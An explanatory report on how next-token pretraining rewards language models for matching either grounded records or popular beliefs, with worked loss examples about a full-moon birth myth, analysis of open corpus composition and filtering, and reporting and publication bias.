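# Grounded and belief-dominated text: where pretraining rewards a language model for being right

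## What is grounded text, and what is belief-dominated text?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from a corpus, an enormous collection of documents that mostly come from human writers and the web. These documents differ in how closely they depend on the things they describe. Grounded text, such as a weather station's temperature record, would have had different content if the fact it reports had been different. The content of belief-dominated text depends mainly on what its writers believe or repeat, and hardly on the fact itself. An example is a web page repeating that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

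A temperature record is grounded text, because a model has to learn something true about the weather to predict it well. Pages about broken mirrors are belief-dominated text. A model can predict them well just by learning what people believe, including the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The corpus contains both kinds of text, and nobody has yet settled whether what a model learns from grounded text improves its answers on subjects where most writers are wrong.

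### How a language model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model receives a stretch of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero if that probability was near 1 and large if it was near 0. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. If it is given the first lines of a recipe, it will continue the recipe.

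This procedure never checks whether a text is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) describes language modelling as training a system to imitate what people would say or write in a given context. If a document contains a mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake. Whether being right about the world lowers the loss therefore depends on what determined the document's words.

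### The counterfactual test

A text is grounded in a fact if the text would have been different had the fact been different. Suppose it was 17 degrees outside at noon and the station's log reads 17. The log is grounded, because it would have read 12 if the temperature had been 12. The web page about broken mirrors would most likely read the same even if breaking a mirror did affect people's luck, for good or bad, so it is belief-dominated.

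Behind the two answers lie two causal chains. Grounded text comes about like this:

world → instrument → text

"Instrument" is meant broadly here. A thermometer counts, and so does a computer running a program or a referee with a scorecard. Belief-dominated text takes a longer way:

world → belief → culture → text

The first link in the longer chain, from the world to the belief, is the weak one, but the later links can be very strong. If people had come to believe that a broken mirror brings good luck, web pages would have changed to match. Belief-dominated text therefore depends on what people think, and it is a good source on that subject. A horoscope column contains a lot of information about astrologers but almost none about the coming week, so the test works only once someone has named the fact in question. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) makes a similar observation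 about models that learn from human ratings. What raters approve of is a fact about a population, and a model can follow that fact closely while its statements about everything else become less accurate.

A text can pass the test and still be false. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, every entry in its log is wrong, but the entries still change with the temperature. A proverb may happen to be right even though it fails the test.

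The test borrows from Robert Nozick, who proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his theory is called "truth-tracking" because the belief has to follow the truth across situations close to the actual one. The test used here applies this idea to documents instead of beliefs, and it does not require the document to be true.

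"Grounding" also has an older meaning in debates about AI. Coelho Mollo (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, asks whether a language model's internal states and outputs refer to anything in the world, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists several other senses, including sensorimotor and communicative grounding. In this report, whether a text is grounded is a question about where the document came from, and one can answer it without taking a side on what models mean.

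### From thermometer logs to proverbs

Few texts sit at either extreme. The table puts some familiar kinds in rough order, from the most grounded to the least.

| Text | Fact in question | What would have changed had the fact been otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer log | The temperature at a given hour | The number, automatically |
| Program output | What the code computes from its input | The output, on every run |
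| Match score | The goals scored | The score; a wrong one draws complaints within minutes |
| Results section of a paper | The size of an effect | Usually the numbers, though the choice of analysis loosens the tie |
| News report | An event and its causes | The who, where and when; the explanation much less |
| Textbook | An established finding | The passage, but perhaps only after years of correction |
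| Health forum | Whether a remedy works | Little, since a useless remedy can earn the same praise |
| Proverb | Whether the advice is sound | Almost nothing |

A single document can belong in several rows. For example, an election report gives the vote count, which is grounded, and then explains why people voted as they did, and that explanation may depend more on what commentators already thought.

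Textbooks are the most interesting entry because they are written from people's beliefs and still end up fairly close to the facts. Reynolds gives the example of fever. Over a long period, people have corrected feelings of heat, thermometer readings, calibration standards and medical thresholds against one another, so the beliefs in a textbook's account of fever have been checked many times against patients and instruments. This correction is much weaker on a health forum.

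### Hard cases

The wording of a text is a poor guide to whether it is grounded or belief-dominated. Reynolds gives the example "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". When a laboratory writes this after a calibrated test, the number depends on the lead in the sample. A language model can produce the same sentence because numbers of that size are common in such reports, in which case the number doesn't depend on the sample. The two sentences differ only in how they were produced, which pretraining doesn't show the model.

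A copied statistic is harder to classify. Suppose an agency measures lead in a city's water and five hundred websites repeat the figure. The copies are grounded in the sense that they would have been different if the measurement had been different. But they depend only on the water as it was on the day of the measurement. Reynolds makes this point about a value copied from yesterday's database, which no change in today's sample can affect. The copies also contain no more information about the water than the original did, but all five hundred count in the loss unless developers remove the duplicates. And if the original figure was a guess, the copies are belief-dominated, however precise the figure looks.

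A faked log is a clearer case. If a technician sleeps through the night shift and fills in plausible temperatures the next morning, the page looks like every other page in the book, but it fails the test. Reynolds calls a supposed source of information "decorative" when it keeps the outward signs of measurement but puts no real constraint on the result. The faked entries still have some connection to the world, since the technician knows roughly how cold the nights are in March, but they follow that belief rather than the actual temperature outside.

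Whether an expert's opinion is grounded depends on whether the expert finds out about mistakes. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, so sloppy beliefs do not last long. Someone who forecasts the politics of the next half-century may be just as learned and confident, but will never find out whether the forecast was right. Reynolds notes that testimony means something different when it is backed by records, instruments and correction.

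Volume and consistency don't show that text is grounded. Reynolds warns that dense propaganda can leave traces in a trained model as persistent as those of a measurement literature. Both consist of many texts that agree. Whether text is grounded depends on what its writers corrected it against, and propagandists correct theirs against the audience or the party line. These distinctions are a conceptual proposal, and Reynolds offers predictions for testing them rather than experimental results. Even so, they show that agreement among sources does not establish that the sources depend on the fact.

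### Two arguments about what prediction teaches

Two lines of argument about pretraining appear to conflict. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, argued that training on human writing does not limit a model to the abilities of the humans who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

His sharpest example is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from another text, the plaintext. Computing it is quick, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the plaintext from the hash. The person who made the page started with the plaintexts and used a program to compute the hashes. A model reads the page from left to right, so to predict each plaintext it would have to work backwards from the hash. Results sections of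 scientific papers pose a milder version of this problem. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model that has seen only the methods would have to foresee the result. Likewise, a journalist reports an event after it has taken place, while a model predicting the report has to work out what happened from the opening lines.

The argument works because in each case something other than the writer's opinion determines which words come next. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the general point to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality that led to it. Yudkowsky's examples show that the loss keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but they don't show how far a real network gets. A network of limited size will tend to make the easier improvements,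 and learning the habits of human writers is often easy, whereas inverting a hash is infeasible.

Two years earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) had reached a gloomier conclusion in *TruthfulQA* by looking at popular misconceptions. They separated two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that it has learned too little. When they asked GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14812; the correct product is 152,643. The second is that its training rewards the false answer. Lin and colleagues called this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training text.

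The difference matters because a larger model should fix bad multiplication but produce imitative falsehoods more often, since it is better at predicting what people write. Lin and colleagues illustrate this by asking GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version they tried answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

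Evans and colleagues drew the same lesson for language modelling in general, though they called their argument speculative. They reasoned that GPT-3 probably repeats common falsehoods because it is good at what its training rewards, so scaling it up will not fix the problem. One remedy they proposed was to add maps, sensor readings and databases to the training text. This would add grounded text in the hope that it also helps with text that isn't grounded.

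### What the two arguments leave open

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different text. Yudkowsky wrote about hashes, experimental results and events in the news. Lin and colleagues wrote about superstitions, health myths and conspiracy theories, and explicitly set multiplication aside as a subject where training does not reward the false answer. One model could forecast experimental results better than any scientist and still finish a sentence about broken mirrors with seven years of bad luck, because both predictions would lower its loss. Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, since he stressed that models also learn to predict human error.

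Neither argument settles whether learning from grounded text changes a model's answers on subjects where most text is wrong. We call such a change carry-over. For example, another myth from the questions that Lin and colleagues wrote is that coughing can stop a heart attack. Suppose every sentence on the subject in a corpus repeats this myth, but the corpus also contains hospital records, physiological measurements and tables from resuscitation trials. A model trained on this corpus might build a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works (here, the heart) that it uses for prediction. It might then combine facts from scattered training documents, none of them in the prompt, and conclude that coughing does not stop a heart attack. Drawing a conclusion this way is called out-of-context inference.

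Nothing in the loss forces the model to do so. It can predict the trial tables from its model of the heart and the forum posts from its model of forum users, and keep the two separate without increasing its loss. Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, "Models compress text, not reality". Krestnikov's experiments also distinguish random errors from coherent ones. A random error varies from text to text with no shared rule, like a slip in copying out a table. A coherent error appears in the same form in many texts, like a shared false theory or a popular myth. Coherent errors are the harder test for carry-over, because the wrong answer is as regular as the right one.

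A real corpus also contains debunking text, which people write to correct popular myths and which gives the right answer in plain words. A model that answers the question about coughing correctly may have learned the answer from a cardiologist's web page rather than from trial tables, so correct answers alone are weak evidence of carry-over.

Whether a model knows the right answer is also a separate question from whether it says it. Evans and colleagues draw a related line between a truthful system, whose statements match the world, and an honest one, whose statements match its own beliefs. If the base model learned nothing in training that bears on coughing and heart attacks, it does not know the answer, and rewording the prompt will not help. If it has the information but the prompt looks like a thread on a health forum, the myth is still the most likely continuation, so a model that predicts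 well will write it. A different prompt or some further training might bring out the right answer in this second case, though Lin and colleagues caution that researchers have no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer in that sense. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that base models switch back and forth during pretraining between what is true and what merely sounds true.

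## When does predicting the next word pay for the truth, and when for the popular answer?

Many people believe that more babies are born at full moon. As an invented example, suppose that this is false and that a corpus contains two kinds of text that bear on it. The belief-dominated text is prose in which people say whether births rise at full moon, and 90% of the answers are yes. The grounded text is a maternity ward's log of daily births, which vary by chance around an average of 20 whatever the phase of the moon. The same next-token loss applies to both, but a model lowers it on the prose by predicting the popular answer, and on the log by correctly predicting no rise at full moon.

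### Where the loss is lowest

Let p be the share of answers in the prose that say yes, and let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes", with the rest going to "no". If the logarithm has base 2, the loss comes out in bits, and one bit is the penalty for having given the actual token a probability of one half. The average loss per answer is then

L(q) = p · log₂(1/q) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − q))

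The slope of this curve is proportional to −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below p, zero when q equals p and positive when q is above p, so the loss is lowest at q = p. Likewise, with thousands of possible tokens instead of two, the loss is lowest when the model gives each token a probability equal to how often that token comes next in that context. The standard name for a loss with this property is "proper", and *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives this loss as an example.

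The quantity p is a property of the text. The moon's actual effect on births is not in the formula, so it can change the best value of q only by changing what people write.

### The price of the truth in prose

With p at 90%, the formula gives these values:

| Probability the model gives to "yes" | Average loss per answer |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.68 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 10% | 3.00 bits |

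The model in the last row puts 90% on the true answer, "no". Its loss is 3.32 bits on each of the nine answers in ten that say "yes", and 0.15 bits on the one that says "no". Favoring the true answer therefore raises its average loss by 2.54 bits per answer compared with a model that matches the text. But the first row shows that the loss doesn't reward the myth as such, since a model that is too sure of "yes" also has a higher loss than the matching model, because one writer in ten disagrees.

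The model's answer then depends on how its operator picks words from these probabilities. If the operator draws at random, the model writes "yes" nine times in ten. If the operator always takes the most probable word, it writes "yes" every time. Lin and colleagues used the second method in their main test, so on a question like this, a model with 10% on the truth would have received the same mark as a model with none. They also ran a multiple-choice version that scored the share of probability on the true answers, so that 10% could count toward the score.

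The 90% is an average over different kinds of pages. Suppose 88 of every 100 answers come from parenting forums, where 87 say "yes", and the other 12 come from science columns, where 3 say "yes". A model that distinguishes the two will give "yes" a probability of about 99% in the forums and 25% in the columns, and its average loss will fall from 0.47 to 0.18 bits. In the columns, it will now give the true answer, "no", a higher probability than "yes". So the loss rewards the model for identifying the kind of page and adjusting its prediction to match.

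Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts that encouraged truthful or untruthful answers. The wording significantly affected how often the model avoided saying something false, but not how often its answers were both true and informative. Since they counted "No comment" as truthful, the prompt that encouraged truthful answers probably led the model to evade more often rather than to answer correctly more often.

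### The reward for the truth in the log

Births in the ward follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a day when they happen independently and at a steady rate. With an average of 20 births a day, the daily count typically differs from that average by four or five. If each count is a single token, even the best possible model has an average loss of about 4.2 bits per row from unavoidable noise, because nobody can know in advance whether a day will bring 17 births or 23.

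A model that applies the folk belief to the log predicts an average of 24 births at full moon. On a full-moon day with k births, its penalty exceeds the correct model's by k · ln(20/24) + 4, using natural logarithms. Since k averages 20, the average excess is 20 · ln(20/24) + 4 = 0.354, which is 0.51 bits. A full moon comes once in 29.5 days, so the loss averaged over all rows rises by 0.017 bits, or about 0.4% of the noise.

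On many single nights, the folk belief predicts better than the truth. Whenever the ward has 22 or more births at full moon, the model that predicts 24 has a lower loss than the one that predicts 20, and this happens by chance on roughly 36% of full-moon days. The advantage of the truth only becomes clear over many rows. After 20 full moons, or about 19 months, it totals 10 bits on average, which makes the record about a thousand times more probable under a steady 20 than under the folk belief.

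The reward for correcting an error also shrinks faster than the error itself. A model that predicts 21 births at full moon instead of 24 has a quarter of the error but only about a fifteenth of the penalty, 0.035 bits per full-moon row. Training on the log therefore gives a model little incentive to correct a large error and almost none to correct a small one.

Over a year of the ward log, a model that predicts from the folk belief has about 6.3 bits of extra loss. A model that predicts the true answer in prose accumulates that much in two or three answers. If a model had to give one answer everywhere, the popular answer would give the lower total loss unless the corpus held a great many ward logs. But the loss doesn't require a single answer, because the model can make a different prediction in each context.

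This example is also limited as evidence of knowledge, because the moon has no effect on births, and a model that ignores it completely will predict the log as well as possible. The model's low loss shows that it doesn't use the myth when predicting the log, but it needn't have learned that the moon makes no difference. If births rose to 24 at full moon, the model would have to find the pattern in the dates to predict as well as possible, and finding it would lower the loss by 0.54 bits per full-moon row. Low loss on grounded text is better evidence that a model has learned something when there is an effect to learn.

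### Papers that print the data and then discuss it

So far, knowing the truth has helped the model predict only numbers. It can also help the model predict prose if researchers print the ward's log in a paper and then discuss the folk belief.

A table might show the same average number of births at every phase of the moon, followed by a sentence that begins "Births at full moon were". If 95% of authors with such a table continue with "no more frequent" and the rest with "more frequent", a model that matches those percentages has an average loss of 0.29 bits on this choice. A model that still puts 90% on the popular answer, "more frequent", has an average loss of 3.16 bits. Favoring the true answer lowers the loss by 2.88 bits in one sentence, as much as it does over about 167 days of the log.

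In the text after the table, the model is rewarded for reading the table correctly, which isn't quite the same as knowing the fact. A year has only about twelve full moons, and in about one year in six, chance alone will raise the ward's full-moon average to 21.3 or higher. If the paper reports a chance rise like this as a real increase, "more frequent" is the better prediction even though it is false.

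In an abstract, however, the finding comes before the data, so the model has no table to read. Tom Shlomi noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If the model has already learned from earlier documents that births do not follow the moon, that knowledge lowers its loss on the abstract's ordinary words. The model could have learned this from other ward logs, but also from other papers that state it outright.

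A few lines later in the same paper, the popular answer may be the better prediction. The right continuation of "Many midwives believe that births at full moon are" is "more frequent". In the prose of a mixed document, knowing the truth helps a model predict the next word only to the extent that the writers based their words on the data. A ward newsletter might include the month's figures and then a remark that the full moon kept everyone busy, whatever the figures were.

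### How one model can hold the truth and write the myth

The loss over a corpus is a sum over contexts, and a model can minimize each term separately. Assigning 99% probability to "yes" in a parenting forum doesn't raise the loss on the ward's log. The model therefore reaches the lowest total loss by predicting 20 births in the log, "no more frequent" after the flat table, and "yes" in the forum.

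These predictions don't contradict one another, because the last one is only about what people say. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing a person she knows well, who can guess and perform that person's mistakes without being as prone to mistakes herself. An essay published by the AI company Conjecture similarly distinguishes a simulator, the rule that generates text, from its simulacra, the characters and scenes that appear in the text. On this view, the forum user who blames the full moon is a character whose belief isn't necessarily the best information the model has.

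These comparisons show what is possible, but the loss does not guarantee it. The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, and different computations can produce the same probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes this point by comparison with people, who work through a maths problem in mathematical steps, whatever process shaped their brains. A model with a single representation of how births work has the same loss as one with unrelated rules for predicting logs and forums, if their predictions agree. Only experiments can tell them apart, such as training on contradictory corpora or looking for knowledge that does not appear in a model's answers.

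### What training actually reaches

Everything so far concerns the lowest possible loss. In reply to Yudkowsky, Jan Kulveit objected that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss would reward in principle. He pointed out that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we learn little about their abilities from that. A network has limited resources and has to use them where they reduce its errors most.

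Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave an example in the same discussion. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, you see your opponent's move in advance, in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a trained player that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do that, so the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant. A commenter in the longer thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compared training to data compression, where a pattern recognizer "needs to be worth its weight" or the program might as well leave it out. The analogy fits the ward's log well. A network might never learn to make a saving of 0.017 bits per row, but it is unlikely to miss the 2.54 bits at stake in each prose answer.

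Kulveit also argued that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that produced it, which weakens the comparison to an actress. Forum users may reason that because the moon pulls on the tides, it must also pull on the waters of the womb. A network could predict their posts by learning to reason the same way, without also having a better account of births.

Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitating human text caps a model at human level. Kulveit agreed that this claim is wrong, but still thought parts of the argument against it were invalid. The part that still holds concerns only the direction in which training pushes a model. On the ward's log, a model that predicts 24 births at full moon can improve without finding the exact answer. Moving to 23 reduces its loss by about 0.21 bits per full-moon row. On the forum, the same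 incentive pushes the model towards the myth.

Błasiok and colleagues stress that the result about the lowest loss compares all conceivable predictors, whereas real training searches a limited family of them. They show that even logistic regression, a simple standard method, can minimise this loss within its family and still give probabilities that don't match the frequencies. For a match, it is enough that no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would noticeably lower the loss, which is a weaker condition than reaching the overall optimum. If a model gave "yes" 70% on pages where 90% of the answers are yes, changing every 70% to 90% would be a simple adjustment that lowers the loss. They think it plausible, though unproven, that well-trained networks leave few such improvements to be made.

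Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this idea to whole answers and tested it on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They drew many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Then they checked whether the share of the most common answer matched how often that answer was correct. A model is calibrated if, for example, among the questions where 70% of its answers agree, about 70% of those majority answers are right. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Models further trained to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

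*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and reports a similar drawback. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1%. The derivation from the next-token loss therefore describes base models better than the assistants that companies make from them.

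These results are limited evidence about popular errors. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the models with the correct answers to questions such as trivia and school maths, where the answers people write down are presumably mostly right. On the full-moon question, a model that matches its training text perfectly will be 90% confident in the wrong answer. Calibration also doesn't imply the lowest possible loss. A model that gives "yes" a 90% probability on every page, whether forum or science column, is perfectly calibrated to the text as a whole, but its loss is 0.47 bits when it could be 0.18. The evidence therefore makes it likely that base models learn a pattern as simple as a 90/10 split in what people say, but it doesn't establish that they also pick up the 0.017 bits in the log.

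## How much training text is grounded, and how faithful is it to the world?

A log like the ward's rewards the truth only weakly, so it matters how much text of this kind a corpus contains. Any total is an estimate, because developers sort training text by source and researchers have sorted it by topic and format, but no published category means "grounded". Companies also often guard the recipes for their training data as trade secrets (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), so the best figures come from open projects.

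### What open corpora contain

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a table of the sources of 5.93 trillion training tokens. The table gives each source's share of the text the developers collected and of the text they used for training.

| Source | Share of collected text | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
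| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The two columns differ because the developers repeated some sources and thinned out others. They trained many small models on different mixes, measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions, and chose the final mix from the results. Code's share more than quadrupled as a result. Shares also vary between projects. In *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open corpus, code made up 13.8% of the text when each source counted once, and reference material such as papers and Wikipedia made up 2.5%.

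"Web pages" is too broad a category to be much use here. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) divides it into 24 formats. A large language model labeled sample pages by format, and a small classifier trained on those labels then labeled a web corpus of 200 billion tokens. The paper also measures how two popular quality filters change each format's share. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational, and the DCLM project's filter keeps pages that resemble a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

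| Format | Web corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Structured data | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.8% |

Personal blogs alone take up about eleven times as much of the corpus as structured data, a category that includes glossaries and dictionaries as well as tables and datasheets. Each page gets only one label, so a news article with a table of election results counts as news. Wettig and colleagues labelled the pages after automatic cleaning, so the 2.1% also leaves out any tables that the cleaning had removed.

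### A rough estimate

Combining the two breakdowns suggests that between about 1.6% and 35% of a mix like Olmo 3's is grounded, depending on what counts. The low figure includes only pages of structured data, which make up 2.1% of the web pages. The high figure adds news, academic writing and technical documentation from the web, plus everything outside the general web pages, which is 23.9% of the mix.

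Neither number is a true bound, and the two breakdowns describe different corpora. The strict count leaves out every measurement inside a paper or a news report. The generous one includes literature reviews, editorial asides in news stories and a lot of speculation in the discussion sections of papers. Code is hard to classify because programmers write it from their beliefs about what the computer will do, but then run it and fix it when it fails. Program outputs are more clearly grounded, but neither breakdown has a category for them. The real share probably lies well inside the range, with most of the grounded text in papers and code and very little in plain logs.

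### What cleaning does to tables and logs

Most open web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program called an extractor first turns each page's HTML into plain text, and this step alone can destroy a table. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three common extractors in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. jusText generally removes tables, trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells, and resiliparse keeps most of the table but can run columns together. The researchers then trained models with 7 billion parameters on text in which one-fifth was pages with data tables, and asked them questions about Wikipedia tables. Models trained on text from resiliparse scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. The choice of extractor made little difference on standard language tests, which may be why few developers had noticed the problem.

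Simple rules then remove pages or lines that don't look like ordinary prose. Suppose a hospital puts a year of the ward's log online, with a date and a number of births in figures on each row. C4, a widely used web corpus from 2019, "only retained lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark" (quoted in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, 2026). None of the log's rows end in a full stop, so this rule would remove the whole log. C4 also dropped lines of fewer than three words and pages of fewer than five sentences, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

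The log would also be rejected under the rules for Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that at least 80% of the words on a page had to contain a letter, and the page had to include at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "of". The log fails both tests. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes another corpus, whose rules removed lines made up only of numbers and dropped the whole page if the lines flagged by the rules contained more than 5% of its words. A forum post in which someone explains over several paragraphs that the full moon brings on labor would pass all these tests, as long as the writer used full stops.

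Penedo and colleagues measured how much text such rules remove. C4's punctuation rule removed around 30% of all tokens, which they considered excessive, although no other single C4 rule improved their test scores as much. For their own corpus, FineWeb, they replaced it with three milder rules. One removes pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, another removes pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters, and the third removes pages with too much text in repeated lines. The first two would still remove the log. They also kept C4's rule that removes any page containing a curly bracket, which is common in program code.

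Some developers limit numbers directly. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) required digits to make up less than 20% of a page's characters, and the *FLUX* (2026) pipeline sets the threshold at 15%. The developers of Olmo 3 removed PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. The filters for *SWEb* (2024), a corpus of Scandinavian web pages, removed pages with too few letters and digits, including a floorball player's career statistics and a page from an archive of Sweden's 2010 election.

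These rules are reasonable, because most short lines and stray numbers on the web come from menus, advertisements and counters such as "3 likes". When Li and colleagues searched for data tables, they had to weed out clothing size charts and empty calendars. The rules also keep measurements that someone has put in a sentence. Code and papers usually reach the corpus by other routes, and *The Announcement Carries the Cue* notes that newer tools for converting PDFs preserve a document's structure. But the rules test whether a page looks like prose, not whether it is true, so on the web they remove raw records and keep fluent opinion.

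The quality filters have mixed effects. FineWeb-Edu more than triples the share of academic writing and cuts the share of comment sections by almost half, while the DCLM filter raises the share of comment sections by half and slightly lowers that of structured data. Olmo 3 reports that 67% of its web documents were exact copies of others, but deleting exact copies doesn't remove a myth that many people have told in their own words.

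### Reporting bias

Even a corpus with plenty of grounded text may give a distorted picture of the world, because people choose what to write down. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013. Their point was that texts dwell on what is unusual and rarely state common facts, according to the summary in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022).

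An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 2% of sheep are black and the rest are white. Writers mention the color of a black sheep 30% of the time, but that of a white sheep only 1% of the time, since readers assume it. Among all the sheep whose color appears in text, the share of black ones is then

0.02 · 0.30 / (0.02 · 0.30 + 0.98 · 0.01) = 38%

All of these reports are correct, but a model that matches the text will assign "black" a probability of 38% when it predicts a sheep's color in such a sentence. To answer correctly that 2% of sheep are black, it would also have to account for how much more often writers mention the color of black sheep.

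Experiments on color suggest that small models do badly at overcoming reporting bias and larger ones do somewhat better. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colors that language models gave for objects with people's judgments and with the colors mentioned alongside those objects in text. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgments. For objects with one typical color, the models exaggerated the bias in the text by 5.23% on average. Liu and colleagues put similar questions to the much larger models PaLM and GPT-3 and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone. A review of the evidence in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more cautiously that models overcome the bias to some extent but still reflect it. It also notes that people have a similar problem, since blind people's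 beliefs about the colors of animals fit the inadequate information that sighted people put into words.

### Two hundred accurate logs

Scientific papers contain more measurements than most texts, but they overrepresent positive results because researchers are more likely to write them up and journals are more likely to accept them. This publication bias can mislead readers even if every paper is accurate.

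Suppose 200 maternity wards each keep a perfect log of births for a year with twelve full moons. Every ward averages 20 births a day, and the moon has no effect. Each ward should then have 240 births over its twelve full-moon days, give or take about 15 by chance. About ten of the wards will count 266 or more, which is enough to pass the usual 5% significance test, and those wards will average 22.7 births per full-moon day.

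All ten publish their results. Only ten of the other 190 wards do, because a table showing no rise hardly seems worth a paper. Half of the twenty papers therefore report a rise, and the twenty together average 21.3 births at full moon, compared with 20 across all 200 logs. Every count is correct and each paper passes the counterfactual test, but together the papers support the myth.

A model that has learned that the moon has no effect, but not that wards rarely publish flat results, would give a paper only a 5% probability of reporting a rise. Its average loss on that finding would be 2.2 bits, compared with 1.0 for a model that gives a rise 50%. The loss therefore pushes the model toward 50%. It can get there by learning the false claim that births often rise at full moon, or by learning that they don't and that flat results tend to go unpublished.

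Larger studies make it possible to distinguish a real rise from one produced by selection. With four years of records instead of one, chance variation averages out more, and the reported rise in wards that pass the significance test will be only about 1.3 births instead of 2.7. A real rise wouldn't shrink with the size of the study. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning about the selection, but only if the corpus contains enough papers on studies of different sizes and the model picks up a fairly subtle pattern.

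### Records as a sample of the world

Official figures raise another problem, because they depend on what the agency counts. A person without a job usually counts as unemployed only while looking for one. If a town has 90 people with jobs and ten looking for work, its unemployment rate is 10%. When four of the ten stop looking, the rate falls to about 6%, although nobody has found work. The new figure is correct under the agency's definition, but a model that treats it as a measure of how many people lack work will get the trend wrong.

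Some records are more selective than others. A thermometer logs the temperature every hour whether or not the weather is interesting, and the ward's log has a row for every day, but news reports and papers contain what someone thought worth reporting. The cleaning rules worsen this bias because they tend to remove complete but monotonous records. "Ward overwhelmed as full moon brings 31 babies" can reach the model in a news story, while the 365 rows showing that days this busy happen at any phase of the moon are likely to be lost.

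Grounded text trains a model to match what people recorded and developers kept, which is seldom a random sample of the world. The model can correct for this selection only if other texts show how it happened. For example, a registry of clinical trials lists studies when they begin, so comparing it with published papers shows which studies never published a result.

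## What do models learn about the world from records, code and game moves?

A web corpus mixes records with opinion, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model learned something from. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models on grounded text alone, such as lists of legal game moves, taxi routes or the positions of planets. Since they know exactly what process produced the text, they can check whether anything inside the model corresponds to that process.

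### Probes and interventions

A model that predicts legal moves in a board game might keep track of the board, or it might have learned a long list of correlations between moves, which researchers call surface statistics. Good predictions alone don't show which it does, so researchers have to look inside the network.

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program trained to read one fact from these numbers. Researchers run the model on many games, save the activations after each move, and train the probe to predict from them whether a certain square is empty, black or white. If the probe also predicts correctly for new games, the activations contain that information.

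A powerful probe might compute the board position itself from traces of the moves, so researchers also test it on a network with random weights for comparison. Even if the probe does much better on the trained network, this shows only that the network contains the information, which it might never use.

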